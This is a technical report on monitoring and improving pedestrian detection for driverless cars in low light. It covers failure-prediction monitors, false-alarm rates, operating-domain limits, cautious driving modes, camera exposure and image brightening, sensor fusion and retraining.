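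Salvi and colleagues attribute the small benefit to having already excluded the worst conditions. This explains only part of it, since the detector still missed something in about 41% of the remaining images. A more likely reason is that the recorded conditions are the same for a whole street, while a miss depends on how far away a person is and what is behind them. Rules based on these conditions are better suited to setting the limits of the operating domain, as Salvi and colleagues did first, than to catching errors in single images. Their monitor can also keep learning after the company retrains the detector, without starting over.

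### Enlil's oracle

A behaviour oracle is a second model that predicts from the sensor input how well the detector will perform on it. Langford trained one on the balanced sets of conditions that Enlil's search had produced. For an image with lens flare, it works in four steps:

1. One part of the network separates the flare from the street scene.
2. A second part reduces the isolated flare to a list of features.
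3. A third part uses these features to estimate the flare's seven parameters, such as its position and radius.
4. The last part predicts from these estimates whether recall will fall too far for all objects, for pedestrians, or for neither.

Langford first trained the last part of the network on the true parameters, then froze it while the rest learned to estimate them. This pushes the network to describe the flare instead of finding shortcuts to the answer. It also makes the prediction depend only on the flare. A flare over a pedestrian and the same flare over an empty pavement should get the same prediction, because each category describes average performance over a set of images.

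Langford compared oracles trained on Enlil's conditions with oracles trained on randomly sampled ones, using 1,200 conditions each. The figures below average the accuracy over the three categories, so pure guessing would score about 33%:

| Condition | KITTI, Enlil | KITTI, random | Waymo, Enlil | Waymo, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 88.3% | 63.4% | 85.1% | 79.8% |
| Lens flare | 81.6% | 70.0% | 67.0% | 51.4% |
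| Raindrop on lens | 85.6% | 77.5% | 72.8% | 63.3% |
| Rainfall | 63.4% | 57.6% | 59.6% | 49.4% |

For rainfall, the main problem was false alarms. Enlil's oracle correctly recognised only 27% of harmless rain on KITTI and 36% on Waymo.

Averaging over categories also gives rare outcomes the same weight as common ones. At the rates Langford found for random flares on Waymo, about 10 of every 590 would harm detection in general, 80 would harm the detection of pedestrians, and 500 would be harmless. With the accuracy reported for each category, the two oracles would do this:

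| Oracle trained on | Harmful flares put in the right category (of 90) | False alarms (of 500) | All flares classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlil's conditions | 40 | 99 | 75% |
| Random conditions | 8 | 4 | 85% |

The oracle trained on random conditions is right more often overall because it calls nearly everything harmless. Enlil's is the better monitor, but most of its alarms on this mix are false, and up to 50 of the 90 harmful flares pass unnoticed. (The number may be lower, since an oracle that confuses the two harmful categories still raises an alarm.)

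Langford also tested the oracle on two photographs with real raindrops on the lens. It predicted trouble for both, which is encouraging, but two are far too few to measure an error rate.

### Predicting missed people

A newer method learns directly from the detector's misses, without the intermediate description of the weather. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, ran YOLOv8 on about 64,000 COCO photographs of people and labelled a photograph unsafe if the detector missed anyone in it. They then trained a monitor to predict this label from the detector's internal features and a description of the image from DINO, a large network trained on unlabelled pictures.

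The monitor turns each source into a list of 64 numbers, a and b, and computes their cosine similarity:

s = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Training pushes s towards 1 for safe images and towards −1 for unsafe ones. The monitor raises an alarm when s is below 0.843, a level chosen so that about 5% of safe validation images would cause a false alarm. It does not change the detector's boxes, so the measure of success is the detector's recall on the images that pass:

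| Test images | Recall, all images | Recall, images that passed |
|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Average of six unfamiliar collections | 29.1% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs, the monitor cut the share of people missed in the images it passed from 35.7% to 15.5%. Three out-of-distribution monitors adapted to the same task barely helped, with a recall of about 65%, which supports the objection of Guérin and colleagues. In bad weather, the share of people missed fell only from 33.9% to 28.6%. The conclusion of *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* also gives a recall of 85% for unfamiliar images, but its results show 34.2%. Five of the six unfamiliar collections contain things like cartoons, sketches and tattoos, so the bad-weather result is the most relevant to a car. None of the six is a low-light collection.

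Some of the gain on COCO may come from recognising crowds. If the detector independently misses each person with a probability of 0.357, a photograph of one person is unsafe 36% of the time and a photograph of ten people 99% of the time. A monitor that rejected every crowded photograph would therefore do well in this test but be of little use on a dark road with a single pedestrian. The company can check this by testing the monitor only on images with one person.

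Running DINO alongside the detector also adds a significant delay. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest checking only every few frames, which would be enough for dusk but not for sudden glare.

Another approach is to check the network's internal representation for the features that a correct answer depends on. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding the network's estimate if those features are absent, even when the image looks normal and the output is confident. The European aviation regulator, EASA, lists the internal representation as a target for monitoring, alongside the input and the output.

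### How many alarms are false

A monitor's error rates don't show how many of its alarms are false, because this also depends on how often the detector fails. If the detector fails on a share b of images, and the monitor raises an alarm on a share d of those failures and a share f of the other images, then the share of false alarms is:

(1 − b)f / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Take a monitor that catches 90% of failures and raises an alarm on 5% of all other images. On a busy street, one image in ten contains a pedestrian, and on a quiet road one in a hundred. The company's detector misses 25% of pedestrians in daylight and 58% at 40 lux. Counting only missed pedestrians as failures, 10,000 images give:

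| Situation | Failures | Caught | Passed unseen | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy street, daylight | 250 | 225 | 25 | 488 | 68% |
| Busy street, 40 lux | 580 | 522 | 58 | 471 | 47% |
| Quiet road, 40 lux | 58 | 52 | 6 | 497 | 90% |

The monitor is equally good in all three rows. At ten images per second, 10,000 images take about 17 minutes, so the car would get a false alarm roughly every two seconds.

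Making a monitor less sensitive reduces false alarms but causes it to miss more failures. Adding monitors catches more failures but raises more false alarms. In the runway study, a check of the aircraft's position together with the two monitors described above caught 97 of the 202 errors per 1,000 unedited images, more than twice as many as any one of the three alone, but also raised 311 false alarms. Dario and colleagues conclude that such a system is unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

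Averaging over time can help if the condition changes slowly. Light that halves every five minutes falls by only about 13% in one minute, so the car can average a minute of light readings before it raises an alarm for dusk. It can't do this at the exit of an underpass, where the light changes too quickly.

### Whether the monitor fails in the same darkness

The table above assumes that the monitor catches 90% of the detector's failures at every light level. If the detector misses 58% of pedestrians, both systems then miss about 6%. But if darkness also impairs the monitor, so that it catches only 20% of the detector's failures, both miss 46%.

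The last-layer monitor in the runway study shows how this can happen. It caught 20% of the errors in unedited images, 12% under mild noise and only 6% under the strongest noise, probably because a missed runway leaves no box for it to examine. But when Dario and colleagues changed the brightness instead, the share of errors caught rose with the strength of the edit, from 23% to 34%.

Zimmermann and colleagues designed their monitor to raise an alarm by default, but a nearly black image may not trigger it. The same image always gives the same two lists of 64 numbers, and training on well-lit photographs does not determine whether those lists agree when the image is dark. The lists are also not independent, because the monitor uses DINO's description to compute both. If darkness did turn them into unrelated noise, their similarity would be close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.125,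 and would almost never reach 0.843.

A light sensor is safer in this respect because it does not depend on the camera or the networks. Dirt on the sensor lowers its reading, which causes a false alarm rather than a missed one. A lamp shining directly on the sensor is more dangerous because the reading rises while the road stays dark.

The company can measure the problem by running the monitor during the same sweep as the detector and recording the share of the detector's failures it catches at each light level. An average over all levels would hide the failure of a monitor that works at 60 lux but not at 10. The sweep should continue until the image is completely black, with a pedestrian still in front of the car. If the monitor raises no alarm at that point, it is treating the lack of detections as a sign that the road is empty.

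## Limiting, adapting or retraining the system

The company has a limit of 64 lux and a monitor that detects, with some errors, when the light falls below that limit. The company now has to decide whether to take the car off the road in poor light, make it drive more cautiously, give the detector better images, or retrain the detector.

### A limit with a margin

Taking the car off the road whenever the light is below 64 lux is the only option that works immediately. In Berlin in December, the car would be out of use for about 16 hours a day.

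The car also has to start looking for a parking place well before the light falls to 64 lux. With the allowance for sensor error, it has to be off the road by the time the reading falls to 77 lux. If it needs ten minutes to reach a parking place and the light halves every five minutes, it has to set off at a reading of about 310 lux. The light drops suddenly in an underpass, so the company also needs a list of underpasses that are too dark to enter.

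A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2023) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. SMIRK's radar picks out any object that the car would hit within four seconds. A YOLOv5 detector checks whether the object is a pedestrian, and a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. The car brakes only if the object passes both of these checks and a final plausibility check.

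SMIRK's operational design domain is a country road with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, in "Clear daytime weather with overhead sun". This lighting limit enters the safety case in four places:

1. The detector has to perform as required in every situation within the domain, so the argument makes no claim about dusk.
2. All training and test images have to match the domain, and together they have to cover its full range of environmental conditions.
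3. An automated check compares the colours of new images with those of the existing ones. Night images would stand out.
4. The test results, such as the share of pedestrians missed within 50 metres, apply only to images from that light.

The argument lacks a reliable check for nightfall while the car is driving. Borg and colleagues first gave the second network the whole image, which looked promising for recognising nightfall or heavy fog. But the network could not tell cones and other simple shapes from pedestrians, so they gave it only the contents of the detector's box. If the detector misses someone at dusk, there is no box and the check never runs. If the detector finds the person but the dark pixels look unfamiliar, SMIRK rejects the detection, doesn't brake, and keeps rejecting the same person in later images.

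Even in good light, the check makes the system miss more pedestrians. On the final test images, it cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but raised missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927, or from 0.2% to 3.2% of the images. That is still within SMIRK's limit of 7%. The trade-off is reasonable for a driver-assistance system, because an attentive driver can brake for a missed pedestrian but can hardly counteract needless emergency braking. This reasoning does not apply to a driverless car, which has no driver to brake when the system misses someone.

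"Overhead sun" is also too vague to be an operating limit for a car, since it's unclear whether 3 p.m. in October counts. Borg and colleagues chose ideal conditions to keep the safety case manageable and did not measure where the detector starts to fail. The company can instead specify a sensor reading of at least 77 lux and a minimum sun angle.

Some systems cannot have such a limit. The US braking rule includes tests in darkness, so the cars it covers will need emergency braking that works at night.

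### Slowing down

A slower car doesn't have to detect pedestrians from as far away. With one second to react and firm braking (7 metres per second squared), a car needs about 28 metres to stop from 50 kilometres per hour and about 10 metres from 25. A person 10 metres away covers more than seven times as many pixels as one 28 metres away, so the detector can find them in less light. The company can measure a separate, lower light threshold for the lower speed.

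MoDALAS, the framework by Langford and colleagues, automates the switch to a cautious mode. They demonstrated it on a camera-guided rover about a metre long, built to a fifth of a vehicle's size and meant as a stand-in for vehicles on construction sites. A behaviour oracle predicts from each camera image how far the detector's recall will fall:

| Predicted fall in recall | Category | Response |
|---|---|---|
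| Under 5% | Little impact | Drive normally |
| 5% to 10% | Degraded | Lower the maximum speed and keep farther from objects |
| 10% or more | Compromised | Stop |

The category is an input to a model of the rover's goals. The top goal is to navigate safely, and it branches into smaller goals, such as keeping a minimum distance from objects and having enough braking power. Each of the lowest goals has a formula that is true or false for the current sensor readings. The model also lists events that threaten a goal, such as a degraded detector, and the goals that must be met when those events occur.

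Suppose a lorry raises a cloud of dust and the oracle outputs "degraded". The program re-evaluates the goal model and finds that the rover is going too fast for this category. It looks up a stored response whose conditions match, then changes the maximum speed and the minimum distance from obstacles in the rover's path planner. When the dust clears, it restores the old values. A simple rule could do the same, but the goal model also covers the brakes and other sensors, and its results can serve as evidence in a safety case.

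A goal that is either true or false can cause trouble when a reading is just short of its target. In the original model, the rover had enough braking power only if its friction sensor read 2 newtons and its tyre pressure was 221 kilopascals. Langford and colleagues replaced these conditions with scores from 0 to 1:

friction score = (F − 1.5) / 0.5, for F between 1.5 and 2 newtons

pressure score = 1 − |P − 221| / 14, for P within 14 kilopascals of the target

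The goal holds if the lower of the two scores is above 0.5. In the example, the scores were 0.80 and 0.95, so the rover continued. Under the original model, it would have called for help over a deviation that might have been sensor noise.

They graded only the braking goals. The detector's categories still switch abruptly, so a predicted fall of 9.9% slows the rover and one of 10.1% stops it. For dim light, the company could lower the maximum speed gradually. If its tests support 50 kilometres per hour down to a reading of 77 lux and 25 kilometres per hour down to 20 lux, the limit could fall steadily from 50 to 25 as the reading drops from 77 to 20. At dusk this would take about ten minutes. The company would have to test some speeds in between, because the light threshold may not change evenly with speed.

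The evidence for MoDALAS comes from worked scenarios with dust, lens flare and small deviations in the friction and tyre-pressure readings. None of them involves dim light. Pandemic restrictions prevented a full-scale trial on a construction site. Langford and colleagues do not report how many collisions the cautious mode prevents or how often it starts needlessly. The mode also depends on the oracle, which may miss more than half of all harmful flares.

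Stopping is a sensible response to a flare that lasts a few seconds, but a car that stops at dusk and waits for the light to improve will be there until morning, possibly in a traffic lane.

### Choosing the exposure for the detector

Automatic exposure aims for a certain average brightness, which is not necessarily what the detector needs. Kristoffersson Lind, Triebel and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Adaptive Computer Vision*, instead chose camera settings that made the image look as familiar as possible to the detector. They measured familiarity with a normalizing flow, a network that converts the detector's internal features x into numbers u that follow a bell curve for ordinary training images:

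log p(x) = log p(u) + log |det J|

Here p is the probability density, and J contains the derivatives of u with respect to x. With one feature and u = (x − 5) / 2, the density is 0.20 at x = 5 and only 0.002 at x = 11, so an image with x = 11 is much less familiar.

A camera on a robot arm tried 200 combinations of exposure, gain, contrast and four other settings, repeatedly making small random changes to the best ones. The researchers then ran YOLOv4 on the most familiar image from each of 13 difficult laboratory scenes. These are the changes from the camera's default settings, in percentage points:

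| | Average | Worst scene | Best scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | +3.9 | −28.9 | +57.8 |
| F1 | +3.9 | −10.6 | +34.9 |

Detection changed little in most scenes, so the average gain depends heavily on a few scenes with large gains. With 13 scenes, that average could be partly due to chance. Some of the chosen images looked worse to people than the default ones but gave better detection.

A single score for the whole image works poorly if part of the scene is very bright, because no setting suits every region. Kristoffersson Lind, Triebel and Krüger (2024), in *Making the Flow Glow*, therefore calculated how strongly each pixel affects the score. Strong effects tend to mark unfamiliar regions, so they chose settings that reduced them inside the detector's boxes. They darkened a room, pointed a bright lamp upwards from a cluttered table, and photographed eight kinds of object from 83 positions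 above:

| Camera settings | Correct detections |
|---|---|
| Default | 45 |
| Automatic exposure and white balance | 42 |
| Chosen by the score for the whole image | 71 |
| Chosen by the effects inside the boxes | 114 |

The gain is large, but even the best method made only about 17% of the 664 detections possible with one object of each kind. No method ever found the apple or the computer mouse, which were close to the lamp.

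The method has two drawbacks for a car. First, trying 200 settings at 30 images per second takes almost seven seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels over 90 metres. Second, if the detector finds a cyclist in the sun but misses a pedestrian in the shade, the method adjusts the camera for the cyclist and may make the pedestrian even darker.

*JOCA* (2025) replaces the slow search with a network that predicts the exposure time and gain for the next image from the current one. Its simulation includes motion blur and noise, so the network can learn to account for the blur that a longer exposure causes.

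### Images that look better to people

Software can also brighten the image after the camera has taken it. In the matched day and night drives by Wang and colleagues, brightening more than tripled a fine-tuned detector's average precision on cars at night. But how much better an image looks to people poorly predicts how much detection will improve.

*A review of advancements in low-light image enhancement using deep learning* (2025) compared published results for many methods. The methods whose output came closest to well-lit reference photographs did not do well in detection, while some with lower image quality helped detectors considerably. The review attributes this to the fact that image-quality measures cover the whole picture, while a detector depends on details in a few places. For example, smoothing away grain makes a dark street more pleasant to look at, but it can remove the faint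 edge between a person's coat and the hedge behind it.

Brightening can also make a detector report objects that aren't there. In *Towards Perfection* (2025), a detector labelled a crumpled piece of paper as a cat after three different methods had brightened the image. *Thresholded Cross-Attention for Reliable Intensity-Chromaticity Fusion in Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) shows a street scene in which one method increased the contrast but probably also amplified noise into false texture. Parts of a brightened image also often remain too dark or too bright and interrupt an object's features, a problem that *WTEFNet* (2025), a driver-assistance system, addresses.

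All three present their own method as the solution, and such examples don't show how often the errors occur. *Unifying Amplitude-Phase Coupling and Reliable Endogenous Priors for Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026), by contrast, reports better detection in very dark and high-contrast scenes. *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025) compared 22 methods on ExDark by fine-tuning a YOLOv5 detector on each method's brightened images. The two best methods were both trained on large sets of artificially darkened images. To find out whether brightening is worthwhile at all, the company should also fine-tune its detector on the same dark images without brightening them. Otherwise it may credit the brightening with a gain that came from the fine-tuning.

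Another approach is to train the brightening networks and the detector together. *AMIEOD* makes three brightened versions of each dark training image and finds whether the detector does best on one of these or on the original. It then adjusts the brightening networks towards the best version. Another network learns to pick the best version of a new image, which may be the original.

*ILLRAW* skips the processing meant to make images suitable for human viewers and trains the detector on raw sensor data. Feeding raw images to an ordinary detector usually works badly, partly because its pretrained weights come from processed photographs. The method therefore replaces the detector's first layer with one that estimates how bright each region is and treats the colour channels differently. Green pixels record more signal in dark regions, while red pixels can still show an outline where the green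 ones are close to clipping. This is useful for backlit scenes, which contain both dark and very bright regions.

### More dynamic range and other sensors

A high-dynamic-range camera is a good remedy for backlight. In the earlier example, the exposure that just avoided clipping the sky gave the pedestrian's coat 10 electrons per pixel and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.7. A second exposure ten times as long raises the coat to 100 electrons and a ratio of 8.9, and the camera can use the first exposure for the sky. The benefit is much smaller at dusk, when motion blur limits how long the exposure can be.

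Thermal cameras record the heat that people give off, while radar and lidar send out their own signals, so none of them needs daylight. Mazhar, Babuška and Kober (2021), in *GEM*, combined a colour camera with a thermal one. Their network multiplies the features from each camera by a weight that depends on how strongly its first layers respond, so a camera that records almost nothing has little influence. These are the average precisions on street images from California, with a minimum overlap of 0.5:

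| | Colour only | Thermal only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.383 | 0.683 | 0.828 |
| Average of people, bicycles and cars | 0.395 | 0.655 | 0.770 |

Adding artificial shadows and highlights to the colour images hardly changed the average for both cameras, which was 0.769. The colour camera is probably less weak than the table suggests. The dataset has labels only for the thermal images, and the researchers could align the colour images with them only approximately, so some correct colour boxes appear to be in the wrong place.

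An added sensor has its own known unknowns. In an indoor test by Mazhar and colleagues, sunlight saturated the infrared camera. A thermal camera can miss a person in front of a wall that the sun has heated to body temperature.

How much a second sensor helps depends on how the car combines the two. The company's detector misses 58% of pedestrians at 40 lux. Suppose a radar misses 20% at any light level, independently of the camera:

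| The car brakes if | Pedestrians missed at 40 lux | Needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors report a pedestrian | 66% | Rare |
| Either sensor reports a pedestrian | 12% | More frequent than with the camera alone |

SMIRK can't brake for a pedestrian its camera fails to recognise, so its radar doesn't protect pedestrians when the camera fails in the dark.

### Retraining on dark images

To retrain the system, the company needs to choose which conditions to add. Langford retrained an image classifier on randomly chosen conditions and, separately, on conditions that Enki's search had found. Both versions were more accurate than the original on artificially altered test images. Random conditions are therefore a low-effort first step, and the company should judge a search by what it adds to them. A search is most likely to help if some kinds of failure are rare, as with lens flare on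 Waymo images.

Good results on edited images can be misleading, because the retrained model may have learned the peculiarities of the editing program. *AMIEOD* notes that methods which simulate night from daytime photographs rely on settings that vary between cameras, so they may not work on a different camera. Results with real night images are more convincing, but in the studies described earlier the recovery ranged from about a third to all of the performance lost at night.

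Retraining can also make the detector worse in conditions that the new images don't cover. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, fine-tuning on daytime images alone almost halved a detector's average precision at night. Training only on night images could make the detector similarly worse by day, so the company should keep plenty of daylight images in the training set.

Even a small loss in daylight matters if the car meets most pedestrians then. In this invented example, it meets 900 by day and 100 at 40 lux:

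| | Recall by day | Recall at 40 lux | Missed by day | Missed at 40 lux | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.75 | 0.42 | 225 | 58 | 283 |
| After retraining | 0.73 | 0.60 | 243 | 40 | 283 |

A two-point loss by day cancels an 18-point gain at dusk. The company could instead keep both detectors and switch between them by light level, but it would have to test the switching as well.

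### What no training can recover

Mazhar and colleagues point out that training on altered images is not enough when the sensor fails to record the information. The company can estimate where that happens before it pays for retraining. At 10 lux, a pixel on the coat collects 10 electrons and one on the hedge 15, with a read noise of 5. If an ideal detector averages n pixels of each, the difference between them, divided by its noise, is:

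(15 − 10) / √((10 + 25 + 15 + 25) / n)

For a nearby pedestrian who covers 4,000 pixels, and for the same person four times as far away, who covers 250, this gives:

| Light | Near | Four times as far |
|---|---|---|
| 10 lux | 37 | 9.1 |
| 1 lux | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 lux | 0.4 | 0.1 |

If a detector needs a ratio of about 3, the image at 10 lux contains enough information to find the person at both distances, so a detector that fails there may well improve with training. At 1 lux only the nearby person can be found, and at 0.1 lux neither can, so the company would need headlamps, a longer exposure or another sensor. These limits are optimistic, because a real hedge has leaves and shadows, which make it harder to separate from a coat than an even surface would be.

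### Measuring the threshold again

Like a retrained detector, an old one that receives different images needs a new measurement of its threshold. What the company has to repeat depends on the change:

| Change | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| Lower speed | The threshold for pedestrians within the shorter stopping distance |
| Exposure control | The threshold on new photographs |
| Brightening software | The threshold and the false alarms on stored images, and the added delay |
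| Another sensor | The threshold on simultaneous recordings from both sensors, including conditions that impair the new one |
| Retraining | The threshold, daylight performance, score cut-offs and any monitor that uses the detector's features or past errors |

After retraining, the test images have to come from different drives than the new training images.

If the new threshold is 30 lux, the company still has to test the monitor between 30 and 64 lux before it lowers its operating limit. The car has never had to rely on the monitor in that range.
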